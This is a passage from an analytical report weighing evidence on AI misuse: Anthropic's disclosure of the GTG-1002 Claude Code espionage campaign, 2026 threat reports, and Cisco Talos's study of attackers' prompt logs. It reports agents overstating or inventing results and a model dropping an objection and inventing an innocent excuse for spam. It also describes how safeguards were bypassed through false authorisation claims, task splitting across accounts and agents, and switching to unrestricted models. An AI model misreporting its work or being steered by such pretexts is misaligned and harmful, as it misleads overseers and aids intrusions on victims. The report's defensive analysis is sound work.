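Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more worrying. It states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

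This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using mid-2025 models, while Anthropic was describing a much newer model used by people who already have money, equipment and staff. Someone with training can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer, so a model may help them more than it helps a beginner, even though they need less help. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its less capable Sonnet 5. It considers the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up experts' work.

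Anthropic based its conclusion about Mythos 5 on human-run and automated biology tests and on its own judgement of the results. A developer can test a model before release and with its safeguards off, which outsiders often cannot do. But it also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed them. The card's summary does not put a number on "significantly", so readers cannot compare it directly with the 1.4 times in the laboratory trial. The statement is somewhat credible because it is an admission that gives customers and regulators a reason to want the model restricted. It would be more credible if an independent group repeated the tests with a comparison group and thresholds fixed in advance.

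The finding also matters for Fable 5, because anyone who got past its safeguards would reach the same underlying model. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest they might lose little of the model's ability on single questions, although the newest model in that study was Opus 4.6.

Trials that compare people with and without a model seem to be rarer in cybersecurity. Anthropic's cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 are benchmarks and outside tests of what the model can do, including tests by AISI. These are more informative about hacking than question sets are about laboratory work, because an agent can carry out an intrusion itself, while laboratory work needs a person. They don't measure how much a novice could achieve with the same agent, since a novice may choose a poor target or fail to notice that the agent has made a mistake. A trial could measure this by giving novices and experienced testers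 the same practice network, with and without the agent.

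## The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

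Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting at least 30 breaches, but 30 is the number of targets, and most of the attempts failed. Its interview with Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, is more useful. He said that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations, and that they used Claude Code to write scripts faster once it was available. He said the September campaign was the most autonomous misuse he had seen.

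### Who did what

The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code, connected it to ordinary security-testing tools and chose the targets. The agents then surveyed each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested ways in. When they got in, they searched for valuable data and sorted it. The agents worked on several targets at once and kept records that let them resume a job days later. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, which such records would have made easier.

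A human operator stepped back in when the attack was about to escalate, approving the move from examining a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's web summary gives the number of these decisions as perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from the full report, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

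### Why the safeguards failed

The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work so that each agent received a small, routine-looking technical task. The techniques work well together because the cover story accounts for requests that sound like hacking, and splitting the work hides their purpose.

Claude could read each request and its tools' output, but it could not check the operators' story. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave Congress further details in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the group spread the work over many accounts and hid where its traffic came from. Anyone reviewing a single account would therefore have found only part of the operation.

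Some requests probably revealed more about the operators' purpose than others. The agents sorted data by its intelligence value, which a security tester rarely has a reason to do, since the job is to show that a break-in is possible. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how openly the operators asked for this sorting or whether a better-trained model would have refused.

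It is also unclear whether the overall plan passed through Claude, where Anthropic could have inspected it, or stayed on the attackers' computers. Anthropic describes Claude as dividing attacks into tasks for other agents, but also describes separate software that tracked progress and combined the results.

Safety training did not stop the attacks, but an automated check prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Anthropic spent another ten days banning accounts and determining the campaign's extent. By then, some organisations had already lost data. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly. That would have caught this group, but also legitimate security testers. Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its cybersecurity classifiers and starting work on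 earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

### Results that the model made up

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

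A false report of success does more damage than an ordinary failure, because nothing prompts a retry and the next steps rely on a result that does not exist. Some claims are also much harder to check than others. Trying a password shows whether it works, but judging whether a document is secret or worth stealing takes someone who knows the subject.

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thinks these errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, adds that getting such tools to work reliably remains a major challenge. His explanation for the failures is plausible, but large companies and government agencies can be hard for anyone to break into, and nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have breached. Newer models may also make fewer such errors.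 An agent that often mistook failure for success would struggle to match GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardened network.

### What the 80 to 90 per cent measures

Anthropic has applied this figure to "tactical" work in the full report, to the campaign as a whole in the web summary, and to the campaign's tasks in Graham's written testimony. These three measures could give quite different numbers. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest runs, the operators' reviews took only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in the report's two worked examples. But the operators decided at each review whether the attack continued, so counting tasks or minutes does not capture how much they contributed.

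The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and was done by people. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a more modest description than the report's "largely executed without human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security used similarly modest wording when it called the hearing, describing the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

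Klein and Graham both estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. This can be compared with the percentage. If the model does a share s of the work and one operator does the rest, then

people replaced by one operator = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

which gives five people at 80 per cent and ten at 90 per cent. The estimate of ten therefore fits only the top of Anthropic's range, and a modest error in the percentage would halve the gain. Graham called the estimate preliminary.

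Part of Anthropic's evidence for autonomy is the speed of the requests. The web summary first gave this as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, so software must have been sending the requests. But an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so the rate does not show how much judgement each one needed.

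Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group raises a different objection in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asks why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when other users have so much trouble. This misreads the figure, which is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it accepted. Anthropic has not published how often Claude refused. Tentler's broader point, that attackers are unlikely to have special power over the model, is fair, but they did not need it. Claude Code bluntly refused when Murray asked it for a hacking program, but the operators used a cover story and avoided such obvious requests.

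### The missing indicators

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on. Murray makes the same criticism and points out that organisations could not use the report to check whether the group had attacked them too.

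Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers, and that Anthropic had notified the affected organisations. These steps answer part of the complaint, because they let the known victims and Anthropic's partners protect themselves, but they did not help other companies do so or give independent researchers a way to test the account.

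Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, and where the model had failed. The ten-person estimate and the account of false results partly answer these questions. A full answer would probably require the prompts and code, which she also requested, and publishing those could help imitators as well as defenders. Anthropic could still have released counts of refusals, interventions and false results without that risk.

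The month before Anthropic's disclosure, the security firm Volexity published indicators for another group that it believed was linked to China and was using language models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. Anthropic had direct evidence that the attackers used its model, but it gave outsiders much less evidence of the attacks themselves than Volexity did.

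### Attribution and motive

Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein cited similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and anyone can keep the same schedule. The infrastructure and targets are better evidence, but Anthropic has not released the details, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. MITRE, a US research organisation, more cautiously describes the group in its public catalogue of attacks as having a "likely China nexus".

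Some critics found the choice of model odd. A security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something in-house, because a large American company was likely to notice. She suggested that the group wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at acting as an agent. The group's effort to hide its traffic also counts against Saade's theory, although the account of that effort comes from Anthropic too.

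Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card calls the disclosure a "marketing stunt". Anthropic does have an interest here; a month later, Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released open-weight models. But Anthropic also disclosed that its safeguards had failed and that its model had repeatedly made things up, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

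Outside confirmation would best answer suspicions like these. According to SC Media, a trade publication, the security community normally looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and government statements after such a claim. SC Media adds that this can take time, partly because victims may want to finish their own investigations first.

Without such confirmation, the account is most reliable on what Anthropic could observe directly. The company had the requests, Claude's answers and the account records, so it was well placed to establish that someone got Claude to do this work and that the safeguards did not stop it in time. It knew less about what the operators did outside Claude, including whether they used other models. Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, but acknowledges it can observe only its own. One detected campaign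 also cannot show how common such campaigns are or whether this was the first.

### Old techniques and the question of spread

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic largely agrees. Its report describes a toolkit that was overwhelmingly open-source security software, with custom code written to connect the tools rather than to create new malware. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Researchers at New York University had already used a similar scaffold earlier in 2025 to automate much of a ransomware attack.

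Beaumont finds the campaign less remarkable because it used ordinary tools, while Anthropic finds it more worrying for that reason, since a group that needs no rare malware is easier to imitate. The company predicted that the techniques would spread and said that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter who testified alongside Graham, also thought the case was important because of the orchestration. He expected AI to reduce the time, cost and skill that attacks require, and to expose hospitals, schools and small businesses to attacks that only well-funded groups could once carry out.

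The campaign is weak evidence for that prediction. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group had a hidden network, many accounts and people who could recognise a false result, all of which a beginner lacks. If building the scaffold was the hardest part, as Klein said, the main barrier had moved from writing malware to building and supervising a system of agents.

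That barrier may be easier to lower, because most of the work of building a scaffold is done only once. Its builders can then reuse it on other targets, sell it or publish it. Other attackers would still need access to a capable model that did not refuse, and enough experience to notice when the model's reports were wrong. How far the techniques spread therefore depends on whether less skilled attackers can get both, or whether better models make the experience unnecessary.

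## Threat reports and recovered prompt logs from 2026

Anthropic had predicted that GTG-1002's way of working would spread to less experienced groups. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's central claim is that this spread has now happened and has reached every class of actor Anthropic investigated.

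A month earlier, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, had published a study of prompt logs that attackers left behind. Talos also found heavy use of AI, but concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved. That conclusion implies that AI mostly strengthens people who were already dangerous, while Anthropic's implies that it also creates new attackers.

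### Five intrusion cases

Anthropic's main cyber cases range from a state-linked spy to one person with a political cause.

| Actor | People and resources | Reach | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage operator | Custom malware and largely automated workflows | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
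| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Several operators with separate tools, partly running on stolen AI access | Thousands of organisations, mostly through breached software suppliers | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking operators | A team that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records, and more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month |
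| Russian-speaking criminal | Previous intrusions into hotel booking and financial platforms | About 30 AI companies in about four days | An AI vendor's access keys, but not the unreleased Claude model the criminal wanted |
| French-speaking hacktivist | One person, running on stolen AI access | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

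The Russian-speaking operator was mainly interested in Ukrainian officials and companies that supply military drones. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Agents did much of the routine work, including rebuilding the operator's malware whenever a security product recognised it. Defenders rely on such recognition to slow attackers down. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can.

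This case has some outside support, which GTG-1002 largely lacked. Anthropic notes that in July Microsoft had described part of the operation, an attack on guests using hotel networks. Microsoft's description helps confirm that the intrusions took place, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

The ShinyHunters affiliates stole data and threatened to release it unless they were paid. One used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another copied access tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, such operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. They also made ordinary mistakes, and one exposed the address of a server and several of the passwords and tokens used in the operation.

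The Chinese-speaking team ran several lines of work at once, some of them unattended. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not establish that a government employed the students. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so "undergraduate" understates that person's ability.

The criminal who began targeting AI companies found one method of breaking in that worked and repeated it with small changes against about 30 of them. Anthropic does not say how many of these attacks succeeded. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

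The hacktivist's campaign is the most striking example of these techniques spreading to non-state actors. Over about a month in spring 2026, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into a third of the 42 targets. The hacktivist then combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches in a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. The victims included donors, party members and some children who had applied for courses.

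GTG-1002 had broken into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The hacktivist's better record does not necessarily reflect better tools or a better model, because a think tank is probably easier to break into than a bank or a ministry.

### What the cases show about spread

Anthropic's central claim is weaker than it sounds, because one example is enough to show that a class of actor has adopted the model. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and acknowledges that they are not typical. They show that some criminals and at least one hacktivist now work this way, but not what share of criminals or hacktivists do.

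Claude's autonomy also varied. Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, while in others Claude acted as an engineering assistant or carried out steps that a person had chosen. People still picked most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious breaches came from operations that a person directed at every step, so a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, which can make smaller victims worth attacking.

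The attacks were mostly familiar ones that used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. The hacktivist, however, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, with an attack that Claude helped to develop. Still, Anthropic sees the main change in the labour required. One operator can now delegate to AI much of the work of finding targets, writing tools and sorting stolen data, which used to take a team.

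Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by having its investigators judge how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. They have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 14 organisations the hacktivist would have breached without a model, or with a less capable one.

### Biological misuse

The same report describes five biology cases. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who used Claude from regions that Anthropic does not serve. None of the cases involves a terrorist group or an individual with a stated wish to hurt people. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm. It presents the cases because the research could be used for both medicine and weapons.

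In one case, a platform that dozens of life scientists paid to use sent Claude a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. A classifier blocked the request, and Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The platform's operator returned within days and began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The project continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its research outputs.

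Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The plans were at a very early stage. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company judged had provided mostly clerical help.

A third user, one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two researchers worked on toxins. The classifier largely did not interrupt them because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

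Only two of the five cases show the biology classifiers working, and one of those two users found another route. The toxin researchers lost access because they were in an unsupported country, and a scientist doing the same work in a supported one might have kept it. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the cases as evidence that a biological attack is imminent. The cases are also weak evidence about lone individuals, who would need far more help than a virologist with a laboratory.

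### Why the strongest models are nearly absent

All the intruders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of malicious use of Fable or Mythos, its strongest tier. This was illicit distillation, which means training a model on large numbers of another model's answers to copy its abilities. The Chinese developer Zhipu appears to have been trying to copy Fable's hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff considered those models' safeguards weaker.

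Anthropic credits the safeguards, and the Zhipu case supports that explanation, but there are others. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was unavailable for part of that month, so people could use it for less than a third of the nine months the report covers. Mythos 5 was never open to the public. Attackers who were already succeeding with Opus had little reason to switch to a model that would block more of their requests. Some misuse of Fable may also have gone unnoticed.

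If Fable's safeguards kept attackers away, similar ones on other models should help too. If attackers did not need Fable, they may try harder to get past its safeguards once their targets improve their defences. Either way, the cases involved models below the top tier, so they are a poor guide to what someone could do with Fable after bypassing its safeguards.

### What attackers typed

Talos used the logs that programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave on the computers that run them, rather than an AI company's account records. Hackers had exposed these files online through their own security mistakes, Talos's Nick Biasini explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs covered several companies' products, so Talos could compare behaviour across them.

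Talos found that operators usually just claimed to have permission, for example by saying that the equipment was their own or that the work was part of a hacking competition, and the model complied without checking. It found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Some operators split tasks across sessions, and a few saved a general claim of authorisation in the agent's memory so they did not have to repeat it.

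In laboratory tests such as FAR.AI's, researchers look for ways to bypass a model's safeguards on requests it normally refuses. The operators Talos studied rarely needed such elaborate methods, because much of what they requested was dual-use work and a false claim was enough to get the model's help.

In one example, a bulk-mail operator wanted to send millions of messages disguised as account updates. The model correctly objected that the recipients had never signed up with the service. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that they were former users. The model could not check this claim, but it withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

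Safeguards sometimes held. One model refused to run attack code against a working website without written authorisation, and another refused to change a company's live systems despite the user's claims about a reward programme for reporting flaws. But the same operator could get a firm refusal in one conversation and help in the next. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking operator attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, the operator switched to a model without safeguards. The agent then copied the database of at least one app, with over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

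Talos does not say how many logs it collected or how many requests the models refused, so its finding that safeguards gave little protection is a qualitative judgement from which readers cannot calculate an attack success rate. Talos also could not always tell criminals from honest testers. At least one of its subjects appeared to be a legitimate researcher following the rules of a company's reward programme, and helping that person was not a safeguard failure.

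### A novice with 2,000 televisions

The clearest example of a beginner's limits is an operator who wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The operator claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the attack software. The operator's own questions showed little understanding of how it worked.

Then hijacked devices failed to connect properly, and the program was too large for the server. The operator could describe these faults but not fix them, so had to keep asking the model for help. Those requests gradually revealed that the "test machines" included nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then repeatedly refused to continue, while the operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines.

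The operator already had a basic working tool before the refusals began, but the refusals made it hard to maintain. An experienced programmer could have finished the job alone from the same code, so late refusals may hinder novices much more than experts.

The model probably did not give the operator control of the televisions, which Talos writes the operator "seemed to already control". The logs do not show whether this person ever carried out a paid attack. The case shows a novice getting a harmful program from a model, but not using the model to build a network of hijacked devices from scratch.

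Other operators also got further with the parts of the job they already understood.

| Operator | Talos's estimate of skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-flooding operator | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool that the operator could not maintain |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker as a developer | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, with no successful login recorded |
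| Bulk-mail operator | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate as a developer | A large mailing platform with persistent faults |
| French-speaking credential thief | Intermediate at running intrusions, novice to intermediate as a developer | Data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |

The bulk-mail operator knew a great deal about how email providers treat senders but little about software. The model built a platform for tens of millions of records, but the platform's messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting them. The operator noticed that the delivery figures looked implausible and told the model to investigate. In much of the recorded work, the model was fixing problems it had caused earlier.

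The French-speaking thief succeeded against only about 0.6 per cent of the systems on the list, but working through it took little effort, and each success could yield passwords for other services. AI made up for the thief's limited programming skill because the thief knew how to run the rest of the operation.

The most advanced case was Hephaestus, a toolkit that could carry out an intrusion without a human operator, from choosing a way in to securing lasting access. Its scaffold divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found several successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that the models had refused. This automated task splitting was much more effective than the television operator's arguments with a chatbot.

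Talos's conclusion about skill is partly circular. Talos had no test scores or employment records for most of these people, so it judged their ability from the same files that recorded their results. Someone whose project kept failing would look unskilled partly because of the failures. The conclusion is more convincing where the logs contain separate evidence, such as the basic questions the television operator asked.

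AI's contribution is also unclear in some cases. One Turkish-speaking operator used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. The operator's servers contained many AI tools, but the recovered conversations did not show that these tools were used to create the mining software.

### Whether attackers still need skill

Anthropic's main finding is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". But Talos found that novices got limited results while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". Separating sophistication into labour, technical knowledge and judgement resolves part of this disagreement.

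Anthropic has strong evidence that AI reduces the labour needed for attacks. One hacktivist attacked 42 organisations and built a search engine for the stolen data, which would once have taken several people. Anthropic also has some evidence that AI can make up for missing technical knowledge, since ShinyHunters affiliates broke into systems they did not fully understand. Talos's cases support both points on a smaller scale, and several of the operators in them used AI to get software they could not have written themselves.

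The evidence that judgement no longer matters is much weaker. Four of the five cases involve people or groups with some sign of prior experience. The criminal who attacked AI companies had carried out earlier intrusions, the ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal network, and at least one of the students had professional experience. Anthropic does not describe the background of the hacktivist, who may have been a beginner or an expert working alone.

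The two organisations also chose their cases differently, which could give opposite impressions of the same threat. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 novices and 50 experienced intruders use agents, and that 1 per cent of the novices and 40 per cent of the experienced intruders carry out a serious attack. That gives 10 successful novices and 20 successful experienced intruders. A company that investigated only the serious attacks would find that a third of them came from novices, and could fairly say that such attacks no longer require expertise. A researcher who read everyone's logs would find, also correctly, that experienced intruders were 40 times as likely to succeed.

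The two do conflict over Anthropic's further claim that intent, not sophistication, now separates state-sponsored groups from smaller criminals. Talos's evidence is compatible with this claim if it means that investigators can no longer infer from a polished attack that a government was behind it, since a skilled hacktivist with good agents may well look like a small intelligence service. But if the claim means that any motivated person can get the same results, the television operator is a counterexample.

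On present evidence, AI replaces labour better than it replaces judgement. An operator still has to choose a worthwhile target, notice when the agent is wrong and decide what to do next. This may change as models improve. Neither source directly measured how much an operator's experience helps, which would require giving people with different levels of experience the same agent and task.

### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found

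Other companies' reports strongly support the finding that simple pretexts work. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described an attacker who, after Google's Gemini refused to help, claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got an answer, and kept using the same excuse for several weeks. Google said it then strengthened its model and classifiers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) still reported state-linked attackers posing as security experts, and Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes the same kind of false role. GTG-1002's operators also claimed to be security testers, so the approach had worked for at least half a year across several companies' models.

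The reports differ more on autonomy. Microsoft found that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the aims and targets and decided whether to attack. It had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. Anthropic's reporting period began three months before Microsoft published its report, so the two reports partly overlap in the time they cover.

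Timing may explain some of the difference, because several of Anthropic's cases date from the spring or later. The companies also have different evidence. Microsoft mostly observes attacks through the email, computers and accounts it protects, where an agent's work can look like a person's, while Anthropic can read the requests to its model. Five notable cases also don't amount to what Microsoft means by large-scale use. Both reports can be right if agentic intrusion was happening but still uncommon in early 2026.

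Google's evidence is closer to Anthropic's. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese-linked actor using publicly available agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. But it also found that attackers, like ordinary people, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. In February, the group had described the gains of late 2025 mainly as productivity improvements.

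The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit Google has found that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals planned to use this one widely to bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular administration tool. They would still have needed a valid password. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

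Google has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, because the code looked machine-written and included an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also argues that language models are better than traditional scanning tools at noticing logic errors like this one.

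OpenAI's reports give the least support to the idea of a new operating model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers fitting AI into their existing methods. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again found them combining it with websites, social media accounts and sometimes other companies' models. However, the case studies in the full version of the February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are about scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns, so they are not a good test of Anthropic's claim about intrusions.

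OpenAI's later cases also show that an elaborate operation can achieve little. In August, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts run from Russia that promoted a fake Israeli think tank. The campaign stood out for its elaborate construction, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that few people saw the posts and that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work. The accounts used ChatGPT to write promotional messages, but not the articles.

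Anthropic likewise found that most of the influence operations in its own cases drew little or no real audience. In a fraud case, by contrast, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, and these exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the model almost always stayed in character. The company needed no unusual jailbreak because it hid its purpose from both the customers and the model.

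### Who appears in the reports

These records cover only attackers who were noticed or careless. Anthropic can miss people who hide their purpose well, and it cannot observe those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. It also usually cannot see what happens in an operation after the work leaves Claude. Talos found people who left their logs exposed, which is probably more common among beginners, so its sample could be less skilled than attackers in general. Anthropic selects notable cases, which skews its sample toward more skilled attackers.

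Attackers' own records can be misleading too. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI found that the operators of another Russian campaign had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and had asked its models to find more events to claim. Criminals have similar reasons to exaggerate to customers and victims. Anthropic therefore treats one ShinyHunters boast, that the group could control electric car chargers in people's homes, as an unproven claim.

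The publishers also have commercial interests in what they report. In its report, Anthropic presents its newest safeguards as effective, supports its case for restricting advanced biology to vetted users, and accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. Talos belongs to Cisco, which sells network security, and Biasini's advice in Axios was to build one's own protections rather than trust the models' safeguards. Microsoft follows its findings with a long list of its own security products. Because Anthropic benefits if its safeguards look strong and Cisco benefits if they look weak, their agreement that attackers now use agents for real intrusions is more credible than either company's word alone.

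Both still gain from making the threat look serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how serious it is. Anthropic's claim in April that Mythos had found thousands of severe software flaws rested on 198 manual reviews, according to Tom's Hardware. Estimates of how much AI helped an attacker deserve the same scrutiny. Companies could make these estimates easier to check by publishing how many suspicious operations they investigated, how many came to nothing and how often the model refused, none of which would help an imitator.

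## How quickly the techniques reach less capable actors

To work the way GTG-1002 did, a criminal or hacktivist needs a way past a model's safeguards, a scaffold, access to a strong model, and the skill to use them. These spread at different speeds, and a newcomer can't carry out a similar attack until they have all four. Even a complete count of past attacks would not show how soon that could happen.

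Suppose a newcomer needs one month to learn a jailbreak, two to get a scaffold working, no time to get an account and 24 to acquire the skill. If all four proceed at once, the wait is 24 months, and it would still be 24 if the jailbreak arrived tomorrow. An open-weight model changes the calculation, because somebody who runs one that doesn't refuse needs neither a jailbreak nor an account:

wait with a closed model = longest of (jailbreak, scaffold, access, skill)

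wait with an open-weight model = longest of (release of a good enough model, scaffold, skill)

Beginners can either bypass a commercial model's safeguards or wait for a good open-weight model, whichever is quicker, but both routes require skill. Skill may therefore matter more for them than anything a developer does to protect a commercial model. Experienced intruders already have that skill, so the safeguards and the delay before a good open-weight model appears can determine how long they wait.

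| What spreads | Evidence on its speed | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a jailbreak | In July 2026, mostly public techniques produced universal jailbreaks of two of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested | Developers fix the techniques they learn about |
| The scaffold | Anyone can download one, and several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases did | A free scaffold may get less out of a model than a good private one |
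| Access to a strong model | Attackers ran on stolen access for weeks, and open-weight models trail by months | Bans, and models that developers offer only to vetted users |
| Skill | No direct measurement | Practice, and judgement that is hard to write down |

### Jailbreaks and scaffolds

A jailbreak is information, so it is easy to copy. It may also stop working once the developer learns of it, which gives anyone who finds a good one a reason to keep it private. Some people post theirs on forums for reputation or amusement, while others keep them private to use, sell or report for a reward, so nobody knows how many exist.

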